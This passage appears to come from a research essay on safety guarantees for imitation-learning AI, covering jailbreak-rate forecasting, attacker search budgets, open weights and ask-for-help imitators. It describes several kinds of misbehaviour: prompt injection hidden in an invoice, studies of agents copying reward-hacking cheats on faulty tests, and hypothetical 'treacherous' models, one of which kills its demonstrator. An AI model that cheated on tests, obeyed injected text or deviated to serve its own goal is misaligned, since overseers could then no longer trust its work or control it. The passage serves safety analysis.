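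Another model then wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, none of them designed as an attack. In one case, the worst paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, a factor of about 300 million. Estimates as small as $10^{-12}$ are rough. But ordinary users often rephrase requests, so a test with one wording per request can miss most of the risk.

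### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Nobody can confirm a rate of $10^{-14}$ by counting breaches. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extrapolate instead. For each test request, they estimated the probability that a random answer would show some unwanted behavior. This is the same quantity as $b(x)$, with a different behavior in place of a breach. Write $Q(n)$ for the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows a power law:

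$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in a small test. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-3}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by that fraction with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 requests and about 1.7 at 100,000. The worst request among 100,000 would then produce the behavior about 2% of the time, even if no request in a test of 1,000 had much more than a 0.1% chance of producing it.

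In Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments, a language model wrote requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst one. Two of the four models tested were "base" models, which have been through only the predictive stage of training and so come closest to pure imitators.

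In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of the worst request more generally, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

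This is good enough to help a developer who would otherwise assume that a behavior absent from testing will stay absent. But the method assumes that requests after deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that users don't adapt to the model. It also works only if the probability of dangerous behavior rises gradually across requests. In the trillion-input example it doesn't, so a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find a probability of zero for every request, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

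The choice of test requests also matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model before its release. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half with GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the team fixed its GPT-5.4 estimates before looking at real usage, and the study used about 1.3 million conversations. Difficult prompts seem to be a poor guide to ordinary use. Replaying ordinary conversations, however, can't reveal much about what happens when someone is searching for unusual inputs.

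### One determined user

If someone may be searching for bad inputs, the developer needs a budgeted guarantee, which sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the chance that a searcher with a stated number of attempts, amount of computing power and level of knowledge finds one. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the inputs the searcher might try are bad, and failed attempts don't help the searcher choose what to try next. After $q$ attempts the chance of success is at most $qp$, so the guarantee holds if $qp \le \varepsilon$. A company that runs the imitator on its own computers can keep $q$ small by limiting how fast people send requests and banning suspicious accounts.

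The limit has to apply to all determined users together. If each has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding a bad input and 100,000 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Once someone does, the others can copy the input.

Feedback can reduce the number of attempts needed from astronomical to about a hundred, as in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no features. A service can hide the imitator's numerical probabilities, but a searcher can still learn from its replies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliably past the safeguards of four leading models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. For some models, an expert who could learn from what worked would find about ten times as many ways past the safeguards.

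A successful search shows that the guarantee fails at the price spent, but a failed search, however expensive, shows only that one method didn't work. FAR.AI accordingly says that its results don't certify any model as secure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the defenses, because an attacker might put in far more effort than the testers. It adds that more research is needed on how the difficulty of an attack relates to overall risk.

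Defenses have generally delayed adaptive attackers without stopping them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, although the expert time required rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

A developer who learns of a bad input can block it, which lowers $h$, the chance that irreversible harm follows a discovery. Suppose each use of the input has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing irreversible harm, and people use it 1,000 times a day. If the developer blocks it after one day, the chance of irreversible harm is about 10%. After thirty days it is about 95%. Blocking does not lower $h$ if the first use is certain to do irreversible harm.

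Blocking an input also depends on someone reporting it, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better channels for doing so. Blocking one input may not stop variants of it. The Go programs trained against a known attack still lost to newly trained attackers.

### When anyone can download the imitator

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. This removes most of the limits on someone searching for bad inputs. Suppose one input in a billion is bad and failed attempts don't help guide later ones. A user who is banned from the developer's service after 1,000 attempts has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bad input. Someone who runs a downloaded copy ten times a second makes about 315 million attempts in a year and has about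 a 27% chance.

A searcher who has the weights also gets much better feedback, because they can calculate how each small change to an input affects the imitator's probabilities. The developer has no log of the failed attempts, so it may never learn that a search is under way.

Developers also can't patch weaknesses in a model they no longer host, and users can disable additional safeguards such as monitoring, according to the UK AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged weakness. No government could shut down copies already on thousands of private computers.

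The search budget for a released imitator therefore has to include everyone who might ever search it, for as long as copies exist. This makes the requirement only slightly weaker than a worst-case guarantee, because even someone with the weights couldn't find the two large primes in the prime-factor trigger.

Even a worst-case guarantee, which covers every input, applies only to the imitator as its developer released it. People with the weights can train it further for reward, and the guarantee doesn't cover the result because it is no longer an imitator. So a developer who wants to rely on the human-level ceiling has a strong reason not to release the weights, however well the imitator performs in tests.

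### What the user could do without the imitator

A developer could compare what users can do with and without an imitator, instead of comparing the imitator's output with human ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for an AI assistant. It covers novices with less than \$30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A hypothetical developer pays testers to get past the assistant's safeguards, records how long that takes, and adds time for the account bans a real user would face. The developer also puts known weaknesses into new training data and updates the assistant every 24 hours.

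The added risk then depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. In simplified form, the expected number of additional successes is

$$\Delta = N \sum_t w(t)\,\big[s_1(t) - s_0(t)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of people who make an attempt, $w(t)$ is the share who would spend time $t$ on it, and $s_1(t)$ and $s_0(t)$ are their chances of success with and without the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people a year try, and 100 of them would persist for a full year while the rest give up too early to have any chance. If the assistant raises a persistent person's chance from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.02 a year. A safeguard that makes people give up sooner can reduce the risk even if it never stops anyone who persists.

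This standard and the human-level ceiling can give different results. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult biology experiment, compared with those who used only the internet. Specialists can write such plans, so an imitator that wrote one would stay within human ability while giving a novice a lot of help. An imitator might also breach the ceiling by writing a proof that no human could write, yet give users nothing they couldn't already get from another AI.

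If five developers release equally capable imitators, and each compares the world with its own imitator to a world that contains the other four, each can conclude that it adds almost no risk, even though all five together may add a great deal. FAR.AI makes the related point that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Comparing users with people who have only the internet, as the Institute did, avoids the problem.

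The comparison is a sensible standard for judging misuse by people. It can't replace the ceiling in Cohen and Hutter's argument, because that argument is about an imitator gaining power for itself, whether or not a user wanted it to.

### Documents and messages from other agents

An imitator that reads documents also takes inputs from people who never use it. Suppose it handles a company's bills, and an invoice contains a hidden sentence telling any AI that reads it to pay a different account. A clerk who noticed the sentence would see that it came from the supplier, not the employer. The imitator receives the employer's instructions and the invoice in one input, and it can tell them apart only as well as its training allows. A document can deliver an input that causes a breach in the same way, although paying the wrong account isn't a breach, because a careless clerk might do it.

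Someone who writes a document that an imitator reads faces different limits from a user. They have no account for the company to ban, but they usually don't see the imitator's reply, so they get little feedback. A single web page can reach thousands of imitators. The writer may also have practiced on a copy beforehand, and a guarantee that counts only attempts on the company's own system would leave out that practice.

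Other AI agents write many of the documents an imitator reads. If those agents are also pure imitators, they have little reason to look for inputs the imitator handles badly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates imitation learning among the methods least likely to lead one system to exploit another, because training only pushes an imitator to match its demonstrations.

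Agents trained for reward are more worrying. Suppose a purchasing agent is rewarded for low prices and practices by negotiating with an imitator millions of times. Training will reinforce any wording that gets discounts, including wording that works by making the imitator behave strangely. The agent need not intend harm, and after this practice it may need only one attempt in a real negotiation. Any estimate of how many attempts such an agent gets therefore has to include those it made in training.

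Text from an AI can also differ from human text without serving any aim, and small differences accumulate. Suppose an agent never chooses a word more than 10% more often than a human writer would at the same point. For a message $x$ of 300 words, the likelihood under the agent, $D'(x)$, can still exceed the likelihood under a human writer, $D(x)$, by a large factor:

$$\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)} \le 1.1^{300} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{12}$$

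An average of one breach per billion human-written messages gives no useful bound after a shift of that size. Most messages would shift far less, because an agent that chooses some words more often than a human must choose others less often. But a developer can't assume that a guarantee about messages from people also covers fluent, human-looking messages from an AI.

### Copies that fail together

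Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an imitator, each reading one message a day, and one message in a million reliably causes a breach. If the copies read unrelated messages, the company can expect a breach about once every thousand days, and almost never two on the same day. If they all read the same message, the average number of breaches is unchanged, but the company can expect 1,000 breaches on the same day about once every million days. An average-case guarantee for single requests is the same in both cases. Recovery could be much harder in the second, because the copies that might have noticed the problem are all affected by it.

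An adversarial input to one copy of a model can also affect other copies. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* discusses a proposal to make an imitator more capable by letting it send questions to copies of itself. If one question in the resulting tree is adversarial, its answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. This is less likely because the copies have some reason to avoid questions that would probably make them fail, but they are also well placed to find their own weaknesses.

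Using several imitators helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. In Go, the strategy that beat KataGo also worked against two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Imitators trained on largely the same human text might share weaknesses too, though the Go results don't show how many. A developer who uses one imitator to check another should measure how often both fail on the same input before multiplying their failure rates.

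### Guarantees against attackers expire

A guarantee that holds against attackers with limited search budgets in 2026 will probably not hold in 2031, because better AI makes searching easier. A search that now takes an expert several hours may later take a novice a few minutes with an AI agent's help. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

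Suppose that finding a bad input costs \$100 million today, and no attacker can spend more than \$1 million. Even if the imitator never changes, the guarantee will fail in under seven years if the cost halves every year, and in about four and a half if it halves every eight months.

Developers can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do, but only if they keep testing. The Institute found that a model's resistance to attacks was almost unrelated to its capability and depended mostly on how much its developer had invested in defenses. Clymer and colleagues note that the number of adversaries can grow after release. The developer they describe therefore keeps testing, forecasts the risk a month ahead, and, if necessary, restricts access before the risk exceeds the limit.

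For this reason, a budgeted guarantee should come with an expiry date. The developer can renew it if they host the imitator, but not if they have released the weights. In that case, the original guarantee would have to cover every attacker who will ever have a copy, including those with much better AI.

### Behavior that spreads without an attacker

Agents can change one another's behavior even when none of them is searching for weaknesses. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed an agent to stop and report the problem. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty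 test expected.

In teams that could see a record of each other's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of those cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. Each network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and Vaid didn't label any work as accepted. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only where the first cheater was, so other things that neighboring agents had in common could explain part of that gap. The team experiments in which he changed only the record are better evidence that seeing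 a cheat causes cheating.

The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents also held the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can come up with one themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a trial in which an agent found a flaw in an automatic proof checker. The fraudulent proofs then spread to other agents through a shared library. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes similar spread through a message board, but cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring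 ways to cheat. Some agents that seemed to be influenced by the board may therefore have been inclined to cheat anyway.

None of these models was a pure imitator. An imitator might well do the same, since people also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it, and human writing records this. Copying a cheat wouldn't put an imitator above human level, because any competent programmer could write the code. But the results are a reason to doubt any average-case guarantee that a developer has measured on agents working alone. If an imitator will work in a group, the stated distribution of inputs has to include what the other agents write, along with their mistakes and whatever the system has accepted from them.

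## Inputs produced by the environment and by the imitator's own actions

An imitator can receive unfamiliar inputs even when no person or program is looking for its weaknesses. The world changes after training ends, and each action the imitator takes affects what it observes next. If an imitator running a power station opens the wrong valve, the sensors will soon report pressures that its demonstrators never let build up.

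### A world that changes after training

Suppose a shop trains an imitator on its staff's emails in 2026 and rewrites its refund rules in 2027. The training emails then contain no good example of a reply to a refund request. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes a remedy. People label a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use, choosing the sample only after the system has acted. If the system can't predict which inputs they will choose, the inputs it learns from don't differ noticeably from the ones it handles.

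This keeps an average-case guarantee up to date, but only after the fact. Suppose people check one input in 1,000, and one input in a million causes a breach. On average, a billion inputs will pass before anyone checks a bad one, and by then the imitator will have committed about 1,000 breaches.

### How small mistakes compound

The imitator's own actions can change its inputs within seconds. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a classic result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose an imitator makes mistakes at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the demonstrator gets into. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

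$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, an imitator whose mistakes had no effect on later inputs would make about 0.1 mistakes per run. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 100.

The gap arises because the first mistake can put the imitator in a situation the demonstrator never reached, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The chance of a mistake somewhere in 1,000 steps is about 10%, and on average about half the run remains after the first mistake, so the expected number of bad steps is about 48. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to a text predictor. The predictor learns with the correct previous output as its input, but in use it receives its own. Their formula gives about 47 mistakes for the same numbers.

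The bound holds however badly the imitator behaves on unfamiliar inputs, because it already allows for the worst possible behavior after the first mistake. The cost can be anything, including a breach. If $\varepsilon$ were $10^{-12}$, the imitator would cause at most one extra breach per million runs. A low enough error rate on familiar inputs can therefore partly substitute for a worst-case guarantee, provided that the imitator reaches unfamiliar inputs only through its own mistakes.

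Ross and colleagues reduce compounding errors with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer trains an imitator on the demonstrator's runs, lets it act, and asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. The data then include situations that the imitator's mistakes create.

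If the imitator's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. DAgger achieves this bound up to an added constant, with $\varepsilon$ as the error rate of the best available imitator on the situations visited in training. If a driver can steer back onto the road within a step or two, $u$ is small, and with $u = 1$ the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.1. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 100 again.

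DAgger helps most when the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes, but the argument for a worst-case guarantee depends on mistakes that nobody can recover from. DAgger also requires a place where an undertrained imitator can safely make mistakes, such as a racing game rather than a power station.

### Guarantees over whole runs

More recent work shows that errors don't have to compound, even without corrections. Foster and colleagues studied plain behavior cloning with the logarithmic score that text predictors use, and measured errors per run instead of per step. A deterministic demonstrator and its imitator act identically until their first disagreement. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the demonstrator's runs are enough to estimate it.

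Their result uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the distribution of whole runs under the imitator with the one under the demonstrator:

$$d^2 = \sum_{\text{runs } r} \left(\sqrt{P_{\text{im}}(r)} - \sqrt{P_{\text{dem}}(r)}\right)^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

As before, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the runs does not appear in it. For any event $B$ that can happen during a run, the definition of the distance implies

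$$P_{\text{im}}(B) \le \left(\sqrt{P_{\text{dem}}(B)} + d\right)^2$$

If the demonstrator never commits a breach, the imitator commits one in at most a fraction $d^2$ of its runs. With a million candidate policies, a million recorded runs and 99% confidence, that is about 37 runs in a million, however many steps each run has. The bound is looser for events that the demonstrator sometimes causes. An event with a 1% chance under the demonstrator could have a chance of about 1.12% under the imitator. Foster and colleagues prove that imitators need more data when the demonstrator acts partly at random, as human writers do, and the looser bound is one way to see why.

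A guarantee over whole runs makes a worst-case guarantee largely unnecessary if the environment stays the same, meaning that runs start in the same way and the environment responds to each action with the same probabilities as in the recordings. Every input that the imitator's actions lead to is part of some run, so the bound already accounts for it, and inputs that no run reaches can't do harm. A headline from 2030 breaks the condition, and so does a customer who writes differently after learning that the shop assistant is an AI.

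The bound also has to be tight enough to be useful. If people use the imitator in the example for a billion runs, a bound of 37 in a million still allows 37,000 breaches. The bound is weaker for real networks. If every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, it guarantees nothing until there are more than 22 billion recorded runs. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, which is more encouraging than the formula.

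Errors can compound faster for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. A text predictor can pick exactly the word the demonstrator would, but a robot can only come close to the demonstrator's angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

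This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. In the proof, the data fit two possible systems, so the imitator can't tell which one it is in. The corrections that steady one system destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would be a poor imitation, and any simple policy that imitates well makes one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, all the learned policies ended up further off course than random actions did.

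The result covers imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the situation. Committing to several actions at a time, using more flexible random policies, or training on demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations can keep errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can prevent exponential growth in every case. But a robot that drifts off course because of these errors falls below human level rather than exceeding it.

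### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The online imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed works in environments that change and never restart. They note that earlier formal results all assumed restarts, which for a driving agent would mean getting a new car after every crash.

The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight that expresses how plausible the model is before any data arrive. In principle the list could contain every program that runs within a time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step the imitator does the following:

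1. It ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number the developer chooses.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to it.
3. It draws an action using these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.
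4. If the demonstrator acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose two models remain. On an ordinary email, one gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator would grant the refund and a 30% chance that the demonstrator would ask for the receipt, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The lowest probabilities are 60% for granting the refund and 30% for asking for the receipt, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. On a strange email, one model gives a 100% chance of granting the refund and the other gives a 100% chance of asking for the receipt. Both lowest probabilities are then zero, so the imitator always asks for help.

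The same rule deals with hidden triggers. A model that matches the demonstrator everywhere except on inputs containing two particular primes will disagree with the true model on those inputs. If the imitator has kept the true model, it can't take an action that the true model rules out, so nobody has to find the bad inputs in advance.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, which would include about 12,000 requests, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

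### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem limits the probability of a bad event under the imitator, given its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Let $P_{\text{im}}$ be the chance that the event happens within $t$ steps while the true model stays among the kept ones. The proof establishes that

$$P_{\text{im}} \le P_{\text{dem}} \exp\left(\left(\frac{t^2 s}{P_{\text{im}}}\right)^{1/3}\right), \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

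where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the true model's prior weight. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$. As $P_{\text{dem}}$ approaches zero, so does $P_{\text{im}}$, but extremely slowly.

In the travel example, if every model starts with equal weight, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The theorem then applies to an event only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. Every possible sequence of events in the example is far more likely than that. So in practice the theorem covers only events the demonstrator would never cause, and it limits their probability to $\alpha/w$, about five in a billion.

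Another inequality in the same proof is more useful for the human-level ceiling. While the imitator keeps the true model, no action is more than twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting in the same situation. Suppose the demonstrator's chance of a breach is at most $\eta$ at every step, whatever has happened so far. Over $t$ steps, the imitator's chance of a breach in a single output is then at most

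$$2\eta t + \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

With $\eta = 10^{-12}$, a million steps and the travel example's $\alpha/w$, that is about two in a million. This works like a worst-case guarantee for the inputs that actually arrive. It doesn't cover a breach spread over many actions, which is what the main theorem is for.

The limit on questions is also loose. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is at most $s$. The imitator can therefore keep asking forever, but more and more rarely. For example, a chance of $1/\sqrt{t}$ satisfies the limit and leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion. In the travel example, the imitator asked 487 questions although $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, so the limit is of little use for predicting the actual number of questions.

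All of this depends on the true demonstrator being one of the models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The developer must also set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$.

The environment can be any rule, random or not, that picks the next observation based on everything that has happened so far. An attacker could study the imitator's code, design the environment around it and respond to every action. The main theorem, though, requires the environment to be "fair", meaning that its responses don't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. In practice, an attacker might be able to tell which of them acted from the timing, if the imitator replies in a second and the human takes an hour. The simpler bound of $2\eta t + \alpha/w$ holds even then, because it compares the imitator with the demonstrator step by step in whatever situation has arisen.

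The theorem does not cover an attacker who changes the weights stored in the computer. It also does not cover a model that does harm through physical side effects of running it, as a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion of the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

The imitator resembles a KWIK learner, which answers only when all the hypotheses that still fit its data agree. With $N$ hypotheses, a KWIK learner that predicts definite answers outputs "I don't know" at most $N - 1$ times, because the human answer that follows each time rules out at least one hypothesis. This bound holds for any order of inputs, even one an adversary chooses.

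A KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, might ask 999,999 questions if it starts with a million hypotheses. A learner that was allowed mistakes could predict whatever most of its remaining hypotheses predict. Each mistake would then rule out at least half of them, so it would make at most 19 mistakes.

KWIK's simplest form also needs hypotheses that data can refute outright. If a shop assistant grants 70% of refund requests, their decisions will never strictly rule out a model that gives each request a 60% chance. Cohen and colleagues' imitator handles random demonstrators by lowering a model's weight instead of eliminating the model.

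Plaut, Zhu and Russell (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024) study when a learner can avoid catastrophe while asking a human mentor for help less often over time. Their learner has no prior weights, but it assumes that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. They prove that even with this assumption, if the inputs can be arbitrary, any learner either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

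They then show two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the mentor's possible policies to be simple enough to learn whatever the sequence of inputs. The second allows somewhat more complex policies but requires the inputs to be "$\sigma$-smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. This is the condition for a bounded-shift guarantee with $k = 1/\sigma$.

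Suppose the mentor acts one way when a reading between 0 and 1 is below some threshold and another way when it is above. Without smoothness, an adversary can keep choosing readings from the remaining gap between the known cases, so the learner always has something left to learn. With smoothness, if the gap has shrunk to 0.0001 and $k$ is 100, at most 1% of readings can fall inside it. In both favorable cases, Plaut and colleagues give a learner whose total added risk of catastrophe and rate of asking fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that also seek reward.

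### How many questions safety costs

In the forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, Paul Christiano raised the question of how often the imitator would have to ask for help. Suppose there are $N$ models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask about all $N$.

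The number of questions can therefore grow as $1/w$. Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a human demonstrator. If so, the imitator might never stop asking questions.

Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than this in the worst case, and said the paper's bound was worse. But Cohen called the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, because most wrong models are wrong about nearly everything. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as each observation keeps ruling out a large share of the remaining models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$.

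According to Cohen, the last models remaining are "treacherous" ones, which predict the human correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some other goal. The number of further questions depends on the total prior weight of these models relative to that of the true model. Cohen guessed that this ratio was manageable, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate.

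Christiano wasn't convinced. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised if the true one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. That difference is one part in ten billion, but it makes the ratio about $2^{100}$. He also denied that a model must be longer than the calculation it contains, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. Cohen's argument makes it plausible that the early questions would be little burden, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The guess about treacherous models concerns a small difference between two very large quantities that nobody can measure.

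Another commenter sketched a method with a better bound for the case where there are two possible actions and the demonstrator never acts at random. Let $m$ be an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all treacherous models. The imitator discards any model whose prior weight is less than $w$. It takes an action if the models that predict that action outweigh the others by more than $m$, or if all remaining models predict it. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

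A majority larger than $m$ can't be the work of treacherous models alone. While the remaining weight is much larger than $m$, each question removes about half of it, so roughly $\log_2(1/m)$ questions bring it down to about $m$. At most about $m/w$ models can be left by then, and each further question removes at least one. The total is roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m}{w}$$

With $w = 10^{-12}$ and $m = 10^{-9}$, that is about 1,030 questions instead of a trillion. Christiano accepted this result for idealized learners and demonstrators who never act at random, and expected something like $(m/w)^2$ questions when demonstrators do act at random. But he thought $m/w$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. He also expected efficient training methods to produce one good model, so running enough models to notice disagreements could multiply the computation needed to use the imitator.

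A developer might approximate the list of models by training several networks and asking for help when they disagree. Another commenter objected that networks trained the same way could make the same errors and therefore agree on a wrong answer. Cohen replied that the paper claims to solve the problem only for idealized learners.

### When the human is slow, absent or manipulated

The theorem treats asking the demonstrator a question as a single step, after which the demonstrator's action takes effect. But a person might need ten seconds to take over a car, and at highway speed the car covers about 300 meters in that time, so waiting for the answer can cause a crash.

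Many copies of an imitator may also need help at the same time, a risk that Christiano raised in the forum discussion. If the same headline leads a million copies to ask for help, and 1,000 people each answer one question a minute, the last copy waits almost 17 hours. In some systems, such as those that control a power grid, stopping every copy at once could itself be a disaster.

The imitator could predict the human's answer instead of waiting for it, which would save time on familiar questions. The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* argues that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake the human would also have made. But the predictor is itself an imitator. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the imitator asks the human when the data don't settle what the human would do, and those are the cases where a prediction is least trustworthy.

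A commenter in the same discussion described how the method could kill the human demonstrator it relies on. Suppose there are $10^{10}$ equally weighted models, and all but the true one predict ordinary behavior until the demonstrator is distracted, then predict an action that kills the demonstrator. If $\alpha$ is $10^{-4}$, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of the models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The kept models almost certainly all predict the fatal action, so the imitator takes it without asking the demonstrator. Later questions get no response, and the imitator gradually learns to imitate someone who does nothing. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, it would have kept every model, including the true one, and asked before acting. Cohen accepted the example and gave the same remedy, a small enough $\alpha$.

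A living demonstrator can also get worse at the job. Someone who answers one question a month may forget how the system works, so their answers depend on how often the imitator has asked. The theorem's fairness condition rules out this dependence for both the demonstrator and the environment.

An attacker can manipulate even a flawless imitator, because crafted inputs can fool the human it imitates. An attacker who can produce an unfamiliar input can make the imitator pass it to the human. If the input fools the human, the human's action takes effect, and the imitator then treats that action as evidence of how the human behaves. A fraudster who deceives a payments clerk once may teach the imitator to approve similar payments without asking the clerk.

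## Inputs and outputs selected by optimization around the imitator

A developer with no hostile intent can still select outputs beyond human level, as an attacker might. Suppose a shop wants better refund emails. For each customer, its imitator writes a thousand replies, and the shop sends the one that a scoring program predicts will please the customer most. If one reply in a million is more persuasive than anything a human could write, the program will probably score it highest when it appears, and about one customer in a thousand will receive such a reply.

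A developer who searches for high scores is looking for unusually good performance, unlike the programs that attacked KataGo and the robot controllers. At the extreme, this means performance that no human could match.

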